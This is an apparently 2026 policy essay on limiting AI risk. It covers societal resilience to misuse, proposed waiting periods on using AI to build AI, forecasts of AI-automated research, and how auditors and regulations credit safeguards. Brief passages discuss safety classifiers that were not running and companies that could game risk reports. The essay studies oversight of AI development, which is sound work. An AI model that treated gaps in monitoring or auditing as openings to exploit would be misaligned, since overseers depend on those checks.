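If an attack gets past the developer, governments, hospitals and companies may still limit the harm. In the uplift model, such defences lower the damage from a successful attack or make success less likely. If better preparation halves both the damage and the chance of success, the expected harm from misuse falls to a quarter of what it was, even though the assistant's safeguards are no better.

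onepercentrule, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, summarises a paper by Bernardi and colleagues that sorts these measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. A city might learn to restart its electricity grid from nothing after a cyberattack, or a country might prepare to rerun an election that a convincing fake had distorted. The case for relying on such measures is that control at the source may not last, as falling costs let more groups build capable models or strip the safeguards from existing ones.

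In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly for resilience. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping models aligned or out of the wrong hands. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the largest economic and social effects would take decades.

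People who expect AI to automate AI research soon doubt that there will be time for this. On 5 November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several researchers who have become alarmed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The article adds that most people who worry about extreme risks still think in terms of a few years.

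Outsiders will find the evidence hard to judge because Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report. METR's measure of pace also relies on well-specified tests, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That result is good evidence about those agents, but it could be out of date within months. This is presumably why they plan to repeat the test regularly.

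Even if they are right about institutions, that doesn't settle whether society will be ready. Regulation, training and liability may delay a hospital's adoption of AI by years, but a criminal doesn't need anyone's approval. Slow adoption can also delay defences. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months. If that continued, a two-year programme to protect a power grid would finish after nearly five doublings, when attackers could have tools about 28 times as capable by that measure. Defenders would have the same tools, so the danger wouldn't necessarily grow 28-fold, but a plan based on the threat at the start would be badly out of date. Anthropic (2026), in its record of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, already finds that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets, with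 fewer resources.

Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms because they know that institutions are slow. They also propose resilience as part of a broad set of defences that includes alignment. That is a strong case for adding a backup, whichever forecast is right. A developer who released a more dangerous model because society would adapt would be using a backup in place of other defences. To earn credit for it, the developer couldn't rely on a general expectation that institutions will cope, and would need to name the backup and show that it exists and works against the particular attack in question. A grid operator that has practised restarting from nothing could supply this evidence for a cyberattack on its own grid.

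Plans can also fail by assuming too little time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving after 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer. Fist and colleagues take a middle position, in which resilience is one of seven areas for immediate work, but they would slow AI research only after it passed a threshold of severe risk.

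### Buying time with waiting periods

If the backup is too slow, the alternative is to slow the hazard. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained that political institutions move much more slowly than AI. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up".

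*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published two months later, calls for a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. A company that developed a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve the capabilities of future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend this period substantially. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January.

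Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Delayed neutrons would be a closer comparison, since a fixed waiting period lengthens the time between models without reducing how much each model helps to build its successor. A waiting period that a regulator kept extending would be more like a control rod.

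*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delays these measures would cause, as estimated with the AI Futures Project's model.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

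The six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, much less than a waiting period does. The delay happens once, and the company's other research continues during it, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low, and stresses that the figures for the longer waiting period are very uncertain.

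Delaying dangerous capabilities by two or three days would hardly help a slow backup, but postponing training can have other benefits. Anthropic says it is using the six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the company finishes protecting the weights before the new model exists, the model will never have been exposed to the weaker security. That is a benefit even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The postponement would deserve no credit if the company did no such work during it.

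The longer waiting period could cover a response like the one-month correction in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but it is far too short to rebuild a country's institutions. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a general pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Smaller delays may be less harmful than his concern suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Limiting the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

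Waiting periods also have to be verifiable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so only the company's own documents show that it delayed training. Work on alignment and security can continue during the 14 days, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work. This is a serious problem for crediting the delay, because research that helps people understand a model can also help them improve it. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check dates and inspect projects, and Anthropic has begun to let some in.

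### What the rules ask for

Nuclear rules such as Part 53 restrict what a safety argument may count on. Amodei's proposed legislation would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, along with testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Evaluators based in the companies would judge whether risk controls are adequate and verify that the controls "operate as described". An evaluator doing that verification might well have found the classifiers that weren't running.

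Requiring a company to assess risk doesn't determine which safeguards it may count towards a lower estimate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeps its own separate policy. A reader would need to know which one Anthropic treats as binding when they differ.

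The American commitments are still being developed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, encouraged companies to admit embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could specify what evidence a company needs before it relies on a monitor or a waiting period, and what it must do if it finds that a safeguard has not been working.

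The auditors aren't fully independent either, because METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's policies. Mother Jones describes the arrangement as far from the standards for bank examiners. thezvi adds that evaluators haven't received the full "employee-like" access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Lifland supports assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models. But he expects the current science of risk assessment to make disputes over such decisions unavoidable. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than make each step depend on a safety case. Such a limit avoids the need to decide how much credit a monitor or a patch deserves. But it slows safe research as well as dangerous research, unless the regulator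 exempts safety work and decides what counts as safety work.
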